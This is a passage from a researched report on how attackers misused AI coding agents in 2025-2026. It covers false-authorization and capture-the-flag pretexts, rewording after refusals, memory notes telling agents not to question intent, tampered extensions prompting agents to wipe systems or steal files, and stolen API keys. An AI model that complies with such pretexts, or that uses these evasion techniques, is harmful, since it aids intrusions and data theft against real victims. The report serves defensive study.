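Graham testified that GTG-1002 used many accounts, each running separate copies of the model on parts of attacks against different targets, and routed the traffic through a network that hid its origin. A reviewer who looked at one account might have found only a few technical jobs with a plausible explanation.

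Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Graham added that the company uses several automated systems to look for suspicious activity, including classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, a standard way of describing patterns found in malicious software. Within two weeks of the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm, one of these systems (he did not specify which) triggered an immediate investigation by staff.

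The investigation took another ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Account monitoring ended the campaign, but only after the group had broken into several networks. Refusals and classifiers had evidently not blocked enough requests to prevent the break-ins.

The two campaigns called for different fixes. GTG-2002's cover story and methods were in one file, so a classifier that read a session could in principle recognise both. GTG-1002's pattern appeared only across sessions and accounts. After that campaign, Anthropic again improved its classifiers, and it also started work on detecting autonomous attacks early and on better ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts.

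### The dispute over the report

Security researchers began criticising the report within a day of its release, much of the time for what Anthropic had left out. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints that attackers used. Companies usually include these in threat reports so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report contained no actionable intelligence. An offensive security specialist known as djnn, quoted in The Stack, complained that little of it was verifiable. Readers couldn't tell which tools the group had used, what it had stolen or how a defender would recognise an AI agent in a network.

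Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This may well have helped those partners find related activity, but it doesn't help researchers without such an agreement check Anthropic's account.

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), many researchers compare the benefits of AI to those of Metasploit, a decades-old hacking toolkit. Metasploit was useful to attackers but, in the researchers' view, didn't make them much more capable. The article also raises the question of how useful the automation was when so few of the attacks succeeded,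 and whether people using older methods would have done better.

Anthropic and its critics disagree less about novelty than the tone of their exchange suggests. Anthropic had already reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques. Anthropic does consider it new that an agent connected the techniques and carried them out, which let a few people attack about 30 organisations at once. The low success rate doesn't refute this, because a handful of intrusions may be worthwhile if each attempt takes an operator only minutes. But nobody knows how a human team would have fared against the same targets, so the public evidence can't show how much the agent added.

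In the argument about autonomy, Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could, while other users got flattery, refusals and hallucinations. The report contains a partial answer. The attackers also had to deal with hallucinations, and they had built a framework and a cover story that most users have no reason to build. The general approach was feasible, since researchers at New York University had developed a similar framework earlier in 2025 that used a publicly available OpenAI model to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

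Klein acknowledged to CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic, though he called it the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen. Claude would list the systems it had found, for instance, but would not start testing them until a human had reviewed the list. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's own diagram where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to work. That is much more human involvement than the announcement's phrase "without substantial human intervention" suggests.

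Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had actually accelerated compared with standard tools, how often people had to step in, and where the model had gone wrong. Anthropic has since partly answered these questions in general terms, but it hasn't published the prompts, code samples or failures that Easterly said defenders would need in order to learn from the case.

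Some researchers also had doubts about the culprit. The Grugq, a security researcher, asked why Chinese attackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it strange that a state group would choose an American service whose owner was likely to notice, and speculated that the group wanted the publicity. Graham's explanation is simpler and fits the rest of the account. He said the group probably chose Claude because it was good at programming and at working as an agent.

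Anthropic has given mostly circumstantial evidence of Chinese involvement. Klein mentioned overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups, and targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. Graham said the operators kept Chinese working hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese holidays. Another group could imitate most of this. Klein said there was further evidence that he couldn't disclose.

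Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic benefits when people take AI risks seriously, and it used the hearing to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Meta had an opposing interest because it published open-weight models. Neither company's interest is evidence of whether the campaign happened as described.

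### Later evidence

MITRE has since added the campaign to its catalogue, attributing it to a "likely China nexus" group and matching the group's actions to about two dozen known techniques. MITRE cites Anthropic's report for every match, so the entry shows that it found the account credible enough to classify, but adds no new evidence that the account is true.

Anthropic staff returned to the case in June 2026 in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which compared 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score, yet it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors and fewer than several low-risk ones. This supports Beaumont on the techniques themselves, and also Anthropic's view that the group stood out for how it chained them together. The paper adds that the group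 compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in more than one country, which is more specific than the original report. However, Klein co-wrote the paper, and the data is again Anthropic's own.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download attack frameworks that provide much of the same machinery. If the report is right, this spread counts against Tentler's doubt that attackers could get agents to work this way. Logs of other attackers' sessions from 2026 contain the same kinds of pretext. The September report calls the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is more cautious than the original wording, although Anthropic doesn't say that it has changed its assessment.

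Some evidence from outside Anthropic predates the dispute. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity published a report on UTA0388, a group it believed to be linked to China. This report did include indicators of compromise, according to The Stack. Volexity concluded with high confidence that the group was using language models, based on the pace and variety of its campaigns and on some decisions that made no sense. It worked from traces of the attacks, without access to an AI developer's logs. The report is useful evidence that such groups were using AI at the time, but it concerns a different group and doesn't show an agent running most of an intrusion.

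### The same pretexts with Gemini

Attackers also used false pretexts on Google's model, Gemini. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published eight days before Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, describes a China-linked actor who asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that the actor had already compromised. Gemini declined to give a detailed answer. The actor then claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag competition, in which players practise breaking into systems set up for the purpose. This time Gemini provided information that could help exploit the system.

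The actor seems to have learned from one refused message to use the competition story. According to Google, the actor kept using it for several weeks afterwards in requests for help with phishing, exploitation and developing web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely.

This actor lied about the target as well as about who was asking. GTG-1002 pretended to have permission to test a real company, while this actor pretended that the system was part of a game and that there was no victim. As Google points out, the same questions would have been harmless from someone really playing such a game. The case also involved much less automation, because Gemini gave advice that the actor still had to carry out.

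Gemini also refused requests from an Iranian state-sponsored group that Google calls TEMP.Zagros. The group tried posing as a student with a final university project or as the author of a cybersecurity paper. While asking for help with a script, it gave Gemini the script's encryption key and the address of the server it used to control its malware. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. Attackers who use a developer's model leave a record with the developer, which is the risk Saade thought a state group would avoid.

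Google disabled both actors' accounts and other assets, and used what it learned to strengthen Gemini and its classifiers. Attackers continued to use pretexts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes the Chinese group APT31 posing as a security researcher testing a tool that connects models to hacking software through MCP. APT31 had Gemini analyse the results of attack techniques against specific targets in the United States.

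This closely resembles GTG-1002's approach, and Google observed it on its own model, so it supports the account of how the attackers got past the guardrails. It gives less support to the account of what the agent did afterwards, because Google had not yet seen state-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" with AI and described their use of agents as a growing interest.

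## Attackers turn agents and accounts that belong to others, 2025 to 2026

GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 ran Claude Code themselves, so they had to deceive it before it would help them. Other attackers have taken over agents that other people set up, or used other people's accounts with AI services. These attackers start with a security breach, in which they tamper with the software that starts the agent, plant text where the agent will read it, or steal the owner's login details. An attacker who hijacks an agent also gains its owner's permissions.

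The model's refusals still stop some of these attacks. In others, the model never receives a request that it could refuse.

### Two tampered coding tools

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that programmers can add to the editor Visual Studio Code as an extension. In July 2025 an attacker got malicious code into an official release of that extension. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that builds the extension used an access token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used that token to add code to the extension's public source files, and version 1.84.0 automatically included it.

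JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the planted code deleted nothing itself but called the Amazon Q agent with a prompt to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) describes this as prompt injection. It differs from the CV with a hidden instruction because the agent would have received the text from a program acting in the user's place, not from a document. A model can't easily tell such a request from one the user typed.

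A person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had proposed a change to the source files on 13 July and received administrator credentials "on a silver platter". The tampered version came out on 17 July. By then, programmers had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, counting every version since its launch. AWS found that a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so nobody learned whether the agent would have followed its instructions. The company replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

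A month later, another attacker's code did run. Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about six million installations a week, distributed through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, the attacker exploited a flaw in an automated check on proposed changes and stole the token the team used to publish on npm. On 26 August 2025 the attacker used the token to release malicious versions of several Nx packages, which stayed available for four hours.

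The malware ran as soon as someone installed a package. It collected access tokens and system settings without using AI. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and prompted any it found to search the computer for files that might be worth stealing. It started them with their permission prompts switched off so that the owner wouldn't notice. It then uploaded the results to a public page in the victim's account on GitHub, where programmers store and share code.

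*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, is the fullest study of how well this worked. Wiz collected the leaked data of more than a thousand victims. The study suggests that using an agent made the malware more flexible and perhaps harder to detect, but also gave it more ways to fail.

The AI step stole data in less than a quarter of cases. Only about half the victims had one of the AI tools installed, and some of those tools had no working login or had run out of credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of its runs failed because the tool could by default read only its working folder. In many other runs, the agents searched only the Nx folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

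The attacker changed the instructions at least twice during the attack. One version falsely claimed that the agent was carrying out an authorized penetration test. GTG-2002 had used much the same claim that summer, apparently with success, but here Wiz links the mention of penetration testing to refusals. The claim may have drawn attention to a purpose that a plain request for a list of files would have hidden. GTG-2002 also had whole sessions to establish its story, while the Nx malware had one message. Wiz does not give a refusal rate for each version, so the size of the effect is unknown.

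The refusals were also unreliable. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes tests by the security researcher Paul McCarty in which AI agents sometimes ignored their guardrails and went ahead.

The agents added little to the damage. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in the more than 20,000 files it examined from the AI search, compared with over 2,000 in the whole leak. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to publish more than 6,700 private code repositories from at least 480 accounts. Ordinary malware could have done almost all of this. But the incident showed that an attacker could use an agent the victim had installed and paid for, without breaking into the AI company or opening an account with it.

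The Nx team has since stopped using stored tokens to publish its packages. The registry now checks that each release comes from the team's build system, and a person must approve each release with a second login factor.

### Project files that agents trusted

Both attackers in 2025 had to get malicious code into software that people already used. In February 2026, the security company Check Point described a way to reach an agent through a project that a programmer merely downloads and opens.

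Claude Code lets a team keep configuration files with a project so that everyone working on it has the same set-up. It applied these files automatically when someone opened the project. Check Point's researchers found that a malicious project could use these files to run commands on the programmer's computer and connect Claude Code to outside tools before the programmer had agreed. Another flaw let the project send the programmer's API key, a secret code that identifies a customer to an online service, to an attacker. Anyone who has the key can use an AI model through the customer's account at the customer's expense.

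These flaws were in the harness, which acted on the files, in some cases before the user had confirmed that they trusted the project. Exploiting them did not require deceiving the model, so even a model that refused every harmful request would not have prevented it. Programmers can address these flaws by making the harness wait for the user's answer before it acts. Prompt injection is harder to fix because a language model may never reliably separate instructions from other text.

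Anthropic fixed the flaws in Claude Code before Check Point published its findings. Claude Code now waits for approval before starting outside tools, and sends nothing to Anthropic's API until the user confirms trust in the project. Anthropic also strengthened the warnings. Check Point demonstrated the flaws in its own research, and its account describes no attacks on real programmers.

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) argues that the underlying problem may apply equally to Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, which also read files stored with a project. It also connects the planted files with attackers' use of standing instructions on their own agents. GTG-2002 kept its cover story in such a file. The same feature endangers other people when an attacker can put the file in a project they will open.

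In June 2026 AWS announced a similar flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's plugins for several editors. Opening a malicious project could run commands from its configuration files, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026). Version 1.65.0 fixed this. Unlike the worst of the Claude Code flaws, it affected only users who had said they trusted the project. That may be weak protection, since Claude Code's users readily approve its permission prompts.

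### GTG-50020 and the AI companies

Researchers found most of the configuration flaws before any known attacker did, but criminals were already planting instructions for agents. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking actor, GTG-50020, who had broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms for money. In one of those intrusions, the actor copied about 26 gigabytes of data and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The actor then turned to the AI industry.

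The first known target there was an AI vendor with an automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated test environment. The actor injected malicious instructions that made the sandbox disclose the credentials it held. These included the production API keys that the vendor's live services used to access several AI providers.

A sandbox restricts what the software inside it can do to other systems, but it does much less to protect secrets its owner has put inside. The actor didn't have to escape this sandbox, because the keys were inside it and worked from anywhere.

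GTG-50020's attack system then switched to the stolen keys automatically. It continued attacking the vendor, along with unrelated targets, now at the vendor's expense. In another campaign from the same infrastructure, the actor attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, using the approach that had worked before with slight changes for each company.

The actor's own agents help explain this speed. For each target, the operator kept a file that defined what to attack, and agents worked in parallel on reconnaissance and break-ins. The system retested their findings before adding them to a report, which helps catch false successes like those Claude had reported to GTG-1002. A second system attacked web applications without supervision. The actor tried one method on thirty companies, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of them lost keys or data, so it is unclear how often the method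 worked.

The actor most wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but more than a dozen attempts to reach it failed. Anthropic found that the actor never entered Anthropic's systems and that all the keys came from its customers. This finding is convenient for Anthropic and rests on its own investigation, though nothing public contradicts it.

Other groups have tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. An outside evaluator may have permission to use a model that the public can't, which makes it a target even if it has little money or customer data. Several attackers used prompt injection to steal API keys from services that repackage other companies' models.

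### What a stolen key is worth

GTG-50020 wanted keys partly for access to AI models. According to Anthropic, an attacker can also sell a key, use it for computing power at the owner's expense, or hide behind the owner's identity.

**Resale.** Stolen AI access has an established market. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that sellers on underground forums openly advertise stolen session tokens, which let someone use another person's account without logging in. They also supply programs that check whether the tokens still work. In one theft Okta describes, nearly 18% of the tokens of one type contained personal details such as names and phone numbers, which are useful for phishing.

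One attacker may find access to an AI service and another may sell it. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes Operation Bizarre Bazaar, a campaign that Pillar Security uncovered in the winter of 2025 to 2026. Pillar's decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. Three connected actors took part in searching for exposed AI services, checking that they worked and selling access to them. Storm-2139 had divided the work in a similar way.

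Techzine reports that buyers paid 40% to 60% less than the retail price for AI accounts, and that the average market price of an account doubled in 2026. Growing demand, more expensive subscriptions or a smaller supply of working accounts could explain the increase.

**Computing power.** Attackers who run agents around the clock can use a lot of paid AI service. Security companies call the theft of such access "LLMjacking", after cryptojacking, the use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports that it has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in cloud bills. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that charges passed $100,000 in one day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access.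 The victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region.

These thefts usually began with exposed or stolen credentials for the victim's cloud account. Some attackers found keys in public code. One group, which Google calls UNC6993, also set up a fake portal for AI users and tricked visitors into pasting in data from a logged-in session. That data let the group bypass both the password and the second login factor.

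Attackers can use a victim's account to run AI services that the victim never set up. SecurityBrief US describes a case, reported by Google, in which an intruder used an exposed GitHub token to enter a company's cloud account, turned on AI services there, and requested larger GPU quotas. Monitoring the company's existing AI keys would not have revealed this activity.

**Cover.** When an attacker uses a stolen key, the developer investigating the attack sees it under a real customer's account, mixed in with that customer's ordinary work. As with Storm-2139's stolen accounts, a ban would hurt the owner more than the attacker. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from several organisations they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity platform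 and worked on a shop for stolen payment cards. A hacktivist also ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys.

Because keys are so useful, attackers now search for them along with passwords and bank details. According to Check Point Research, Bissa Scanner, a platform for breaking into websites, had compromised more than 900 systems by April 2026. It searched specifically for keys to Anthropic, OpenAI and at least six other AI services. In the Nx attack a year earlier, most of the working secrets that the agents found were for AI services and cloud platforms, although the attacker had first told them to look for cryptocurrency wallets.

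### Resellers who robbed their customers

Stolen keys stop working when their owners notice, so resellers need a steady supply. Many come from customers who accidentally leave keys in public code, mobile apps or websites. Some sellers get them from their own buyers.

GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude. According to Anthropic, the group secretly sent its customers' requests to a different AI model. Its software also installed a program that stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

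In another scheme that Anthropic describes, criminals set up websites that offered discounted access to several AI models. Visitors downloaded a program that looked like Claude Code or another popular harness but stole every login it could find on the computer, including those for services unrelated to AI. If a victim noticed and reset an account, the program stole the new credentials the next time the victim logged in.

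Some of GTG-50021's customers may have thought they had found a bargain, unlike the buyers in the Storm-2139 case, who knowingly paid for access to stolen accounts. Anyone who sends work through an unknown reseller lets that reseller read it, including any passwords or code. Anthropic advises customers to buy only through authorised channels.

### An agent built to run on hijacked models

GTG-50020 and the ShinyHunters affiliates already had working attack operations when they switched to stolen keys. In October 2026, the security company Symantec reported on an agent designed from the start to use other people's models.

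Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attackers, that imitated an AI service anyone on the internet could use without logging in. In the summer of 2026, an attacker's agent connected to it and sent its complete instructions, as it would to a real model. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, according to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026). The agent had about 74 tools and was meant to find targets, break into them, steal data and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency.

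The hijacked model would have done the planning, while the attackers' own software carried out the scans and break-ins. The model's owner would pay for the planning and might never learn what it was for. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that the systems the agent looked for included privately run models left open to the internet, internal test systems set up in a hurry, and gateways that connect a company's staff to its paid AI accounts. Most of these accept requests in the same format, so one scanning program can find them.

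The attackers included a jailbreak because a gateway may lead to a commercial model trained to refuse harmful requests. One part of the jailbreak presented the theft of secrets as routine software development, and another gave the model a fictional role in which refusing would be disloyal to the operator. The attackers thus combined the two routes to a compromised agent by using someone else's access and trying to jailbreak the model behind it.

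Nobody knows how well any of this worked, because the honeypot recorded the attackers' instructions but did not run their tools. The 100,000 actions are a limit the attackers set, not a count of actions the agent took. No real model answered the instructions either, so the jailbreak was not tested. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most came from scanners looking for exposed services and from people trying stolen keys. The requests show that many attackers are interested in exposed AI systems, but they don't measure this one agent's activity.

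A day after the first message, the decoy received a request from another address to decode a hidden script. The script would have installed a miner for the cryptocurrency Monero, and its design suggests that the attackers intended it for camera servers. Symantec found no new techniques in the operation, but its researchers were concerned that one agent combined so many old ones, since a less skilled attacker could give the agent a goal and leave it to work.

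Using a stranger's model protects attackers from a developer's bans, but they have to send their instructions to a machine they don't control. Symantec obtained the full set of instructions this way. A company that keeps records of requests to its own AI systems could find similar evidence after a hijacking.

The number of possible targets is hard to estimate. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Wiz found that at least 57% of organisations ran their own AI agent technology and at least 80% of cloud environments contained MCP servers, which connect models to tools. Only 5% of the environments had an MCP server exposed to the internet, but attackers can use automated scanners to find those.

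### Limiting what an attacker gains

An attacker who takes over an agent or steals a key gets all the access that agent or key already had. The NCSC's advice to limit the damage from prompt injection applies equally to stolen tokens and tampered extensions.

The most direct protection is to give agents, and the systems around them, fewer permissions. AWS had given a build system a token that could change the extension's source files. Nx had kept an old GitHub setting that let its automated checks write to the project as well as read it. GitHub made read-only access the default for new projects in February 2023, but existing projects kept the old setting. Strumpflohner concludes that breaches will happen despite careful review and that their impact has to be limited in advance.

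The Nx attack gives some evidence that this works for agents. Gemini's folder restriction stopped almost a quarter of its runs, and Claude refused about the same share of its own. Unlike a refusal, the restriction didn't depend on how the attacker worded the request or whether the model recognised it as harmful. The two figures come from different tools, so they can't show which protection is better, and a company can use both.

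Restricting an agent to one folder makes it less useful for work that involves several. Restrictions also have to be hard to switch off. The Nx malware ran with the programmer's own permissions, so it could start the agents without their usual permission prompts. Some installations of Claude required a person to approve that change first, which stopped the malware there. A limit enforced outside the agent, such as a separate user account with no access to private files, would be harder for malware to remove.

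Separate credentials limit the damage when a restriction fails. The AI vendor that GTG-50020 attacked kept production keys in a test sandbox. If the sandbox had used its own keys, with a low spending limit and no connection to live services, the same injection would have given the attacker much less. Separate keys also need to give access to different resources. Check Point notes that Anthropic's API lets several keys share the files in one workspace, so a key stolen from one programmer could expose the whole team's files.

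Anthropic advises organisations to treat AI keys and agent integrations as seriously as production credentials, the secrets that protect their live systems. This means keeping keys out of code and apps, giving each key a narrow purpose and monitoring its use. Spending alerts are particularly useful for AI keys because an attacker can run up a six-figure bill in a day, before the monthly invoice arrives.

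Owners also need to cancel stolen credentials quickly. After the Nx attack, GitHub took down the pages with the leaked secrets, but Wiz found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled the tokens in bulk. A new key gives little protection if the program that stole the old one is still on the computer, as happened to victims of the fake AI tools.

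## What attackers' own logs show about refusals, February to August 2026

Most public evidence on how attackers get past guardrails comes from the companies that make the models. They choose which cases to publish and how much of each to show. Anthropic published none of the exchanges between GTG-1002 and Claude, and the session documents in its report on GTG-2002 were reconstructions. Its September 2026 report covers several campaigns in depth but gives no broader figures on how much misuse the company detects, as Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. Such reports can show that a false authorization worked, but they usually don't show how often the model refused first or what the attacker tried next.

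In 2026, outside researchers obtained attackers' own records. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex save a log of each session on the computer where they run. A complete log contains the attacker's requests, the commands the agent ran, the model's written reasoning and any refusals, in order. If an attacker leaves that computer open to the internet, or runs the agent on someone else's machine, other people can copy the logs directly, without an AI company selecting or summarising them first.

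### An agent copied from a developer's server

One of the most detailed accounts is *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026 by the security research group OALABS. A friend of the researchers had found that an intruder was using one of their servers to attack other organisations. Before cleaning the machine, the friend downloaded the intruder's working folder. It held logs of more than 1,000 Claude Code and Codex sessions, along with tools and files that documented breaches of at least 14 companies. The researchers had Claude write a program to help sort the sessions.

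The attacker had copied Claude Code onto the server instead of installing it, and the copy still contained months of someone else's work. OALABS put the sessions in date order and traced the copy to a software developer who had used the agent on a rented server, mostly to design websites. The attacker broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and two weeks later copied the whole Claude set-up to a server he controlled. The logs record this because he used Claude for the break-in, and they indicate that he and the developer had both been using the same installation.

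According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), he also kept other stolen copies of Claude in compressed folders, so this was probably how he usually worked. A copied agent may include a working login, which gives the attacker the same cover as a stolen key.

The attacker was careless and apparently not very skilled. He often gave Claude a vague instruction and left it to work out the steps. He also had it edit his CV, which contained his full name and education. Later, he accidentally confirmed his home internet address to Claude. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

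### Ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions

Across the more than 1,000 sessions, Codex recorded one policy violation and Claude recorded nine, a combined rate of just under 1%. OALABS identifies the models as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, both at least a generation behind the newest models by June. flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*, a commentary on the case, also names Opus 4.5 and puts it three versions behind Opus 4.8, which handles requests that Anthropic's safeguards redirect from Fable 5.

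The 1% counts the violations that the software recorded. It is not a refusal rate, because a model can also decline in ordinary words. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that Codex refused several direct requests, including one to scan a live target without authorization and one to print an API key. The software recorded only one violation, so the count left some refusals out.

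The number of sessions is also a poor base for a violation rate. Some sessions contained nothing to refuse, such as the work on the CV. The copied folder also included the developer's own sessions, although OALABS at one point describes all 1,000 as the attacker's. If only half of the 1,000 involved hacking, the rate would be about 2%, which is still very low. But one session can contain dozens of harmful requests, so the share of requests that triggered a violation was probably smaller than the share of sessions.

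The attacker used Codex much less than Claude, and mainly for research and for checking suspicious activity on his own machines, so Codex's single violation doesn't show that it was the more compliant of the two.

The attacker presented his requests as part of an authorized security test. When a request was flagged as a violation, he toned down the wording and emphasized the authorization more, and in most cases the agent then went ahead. GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 used the same false claim of authorization, but here the record includes the failures and the second attempts. These suggest that a refusal delayed him little longer than it took to write another message.

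Most of the violations came near the end of an attack. For each company the attacker broke into, Claude drafted a report in the style of a security test, with estimates of what the stolen data might be worth. Help Net Security reports that when he asked how to make money from the data, both agents often recognised that a real tester would be unlikely to want this. He eventually got suggestions that included extortion and selling access to the victims' networks. In one session he described the question as security research, and Claude ranked the companies by likely ransom in a file titled "Goldmine". Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

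So the agents were most cautious when caution could help the victims least, because the attacker already had the data. The cover story fitted scanning a server and testing a weakness, which are normal parts of a security test, but it stopped fitting when he wanted to sell the results.

The guardrails flagged the researchers themselves for several policy violations while they were building their program for reading the logs, though this work was legitimate. The attacker's requests read like a consultant's, whereas the researchers' material was full of attacks, which may be why it looked suspicious.

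### Repeated refusals in the Mexican breach

An attacker can also succeed against a model that repeatedly objects. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies, according to the security company Gambit Security. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government ...* describes a small group, while Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* describes a single operator. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government ...* reports that Gambit discovered the breach after finding the attacker's conversations with Claude openly accessible online.

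The pretext was a bug bounty, a programme in which an organisation pays outsiders to report security flaws. Gambit found that it took 40 minutes to get past Claude's guardrails. That can only be the time to the first success, because Claude continued to refuse some requests afterwards. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, described resistance "throughout the campaign" in the company's report, quoted by Live Science. Claude questioned whether the work was legitimate, asked for evidence of authorization and declined to write certain tools.

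Claude also objected to requests to delete logs and command histories, SC Media reports. These requests didn't fit the attacker's story either, since someone hunting for bugs with permission has little reason to hide the traces. The attacker reworded some of the refused requests until Claude complied. When Claude stopped responding to others, the attacker asked ChatGPT how to move through the network, according to *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools, Stealing 150GB of Data*, a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team.

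These refusals were minor obstacles. The attacker sent just over 1,000 prompts, which led to more than 5,000 commands. That is an average of about five commands per prompt, or more per accepted prompt if many were refused. Claude generated and ran about three quarters of the remote activity during the intrusion. CovertSwarm, a security testing company, describes an attacker who kept trying until the guardrails failed.

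The scale of the theft is less certain than the misuse of Claude. Gambit counted about 195 million identities and tax records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so that figure must include companies, dead people or duplicates. According to SC Media, the tax authority and the electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. The state of Jalisco told reporters that only federal networks were affected, according to Claims Journal. Anthropic confirmed the activity and banned the accounts, which supports Gambit's description of how the attacker used Claude but doesn't show how much data was stolen.

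The attacks may have continued after the bans. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, considers attacks from June 2026 related to the Mexican breach. In both cases, the attackers used several models, including Claude and GPT-4.1, to solve problems as they arose.

### Claims that the models did not check

A report published on 4 August 2026 by Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, draws on logs from many attackers, gathered from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the attackers got models to comply by claiming to have permission, across models and platforms. The researchers found no elaborate technical tricks, such as encoded messages.

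Many attackers claimed to own the equipment they were attacking. One set of 64 sessions came from a Portuguese-speaking operator in Brazil who may have been doing some real consultancy. The model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorization, and it declined to build a fake personnel form for stealing passwords. In other conversations, it started attacking logins after only a brief claim to own the site or server. In one log it tried about 1.9 million passwords, none of which worked.

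Other attackers described the work as a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag competition. A China-linked actor had used the competition story with Gemini in 2025. A Chinese-speaking operator repeated it through two very long sessions, during which the agent took more than 4,200 actions. The targets appeared to be live services, including platforms that stream from surveillance cameras, and the agent found a way to watch recordings without an account. The model didn't need outside proof to doubt the story, because it was examining the services itself.

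Some attackers saved permissions so they didn't have to repeat them. A Russian-speaking fraudster building a chatbot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency saved a note in the agent's memory saying that all targets had prior approval and that the agent shouldn't question the user's intentions. The note applied to every later session, much as GTG-2002's file had. A French-speaking operator collecting passwords from vulnerable websites had pre-approved 121 types of command, so the agent could run them without asking.

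Attackers also commonly split risky work across several sessions and files. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that some opened a new session partway through a task, which can keep earlier warning signs out of the model's context.

In most of the logs, an attacker made a claim and the model complied, but nobody knows whether the model would have complied without it. Better evidence of the claims' effect comes from conversations in which a model objected, the user added a claim, and the model changed its answer. Cisco Talos describes a particularly clear example.

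### One claim that reversed a judgement

The operator in this case ran a bulk email system with tens of millions of addresses in its database. He tested which old addresses still worked by sending them real messages disguised as routine account notices. An AI agent built and ran most of the system over five recorded sessions.

When he asked about the law, the model sensibly distinguished between cleaning up a company's own mailing list and writing to people who had never signed up. It identified some of the addresses as those of an unrelated shopping service's customers, and called the messages "phishing-adjacent". After he argued, the model conceded the general legal point but still objected to the misleading subject lines.

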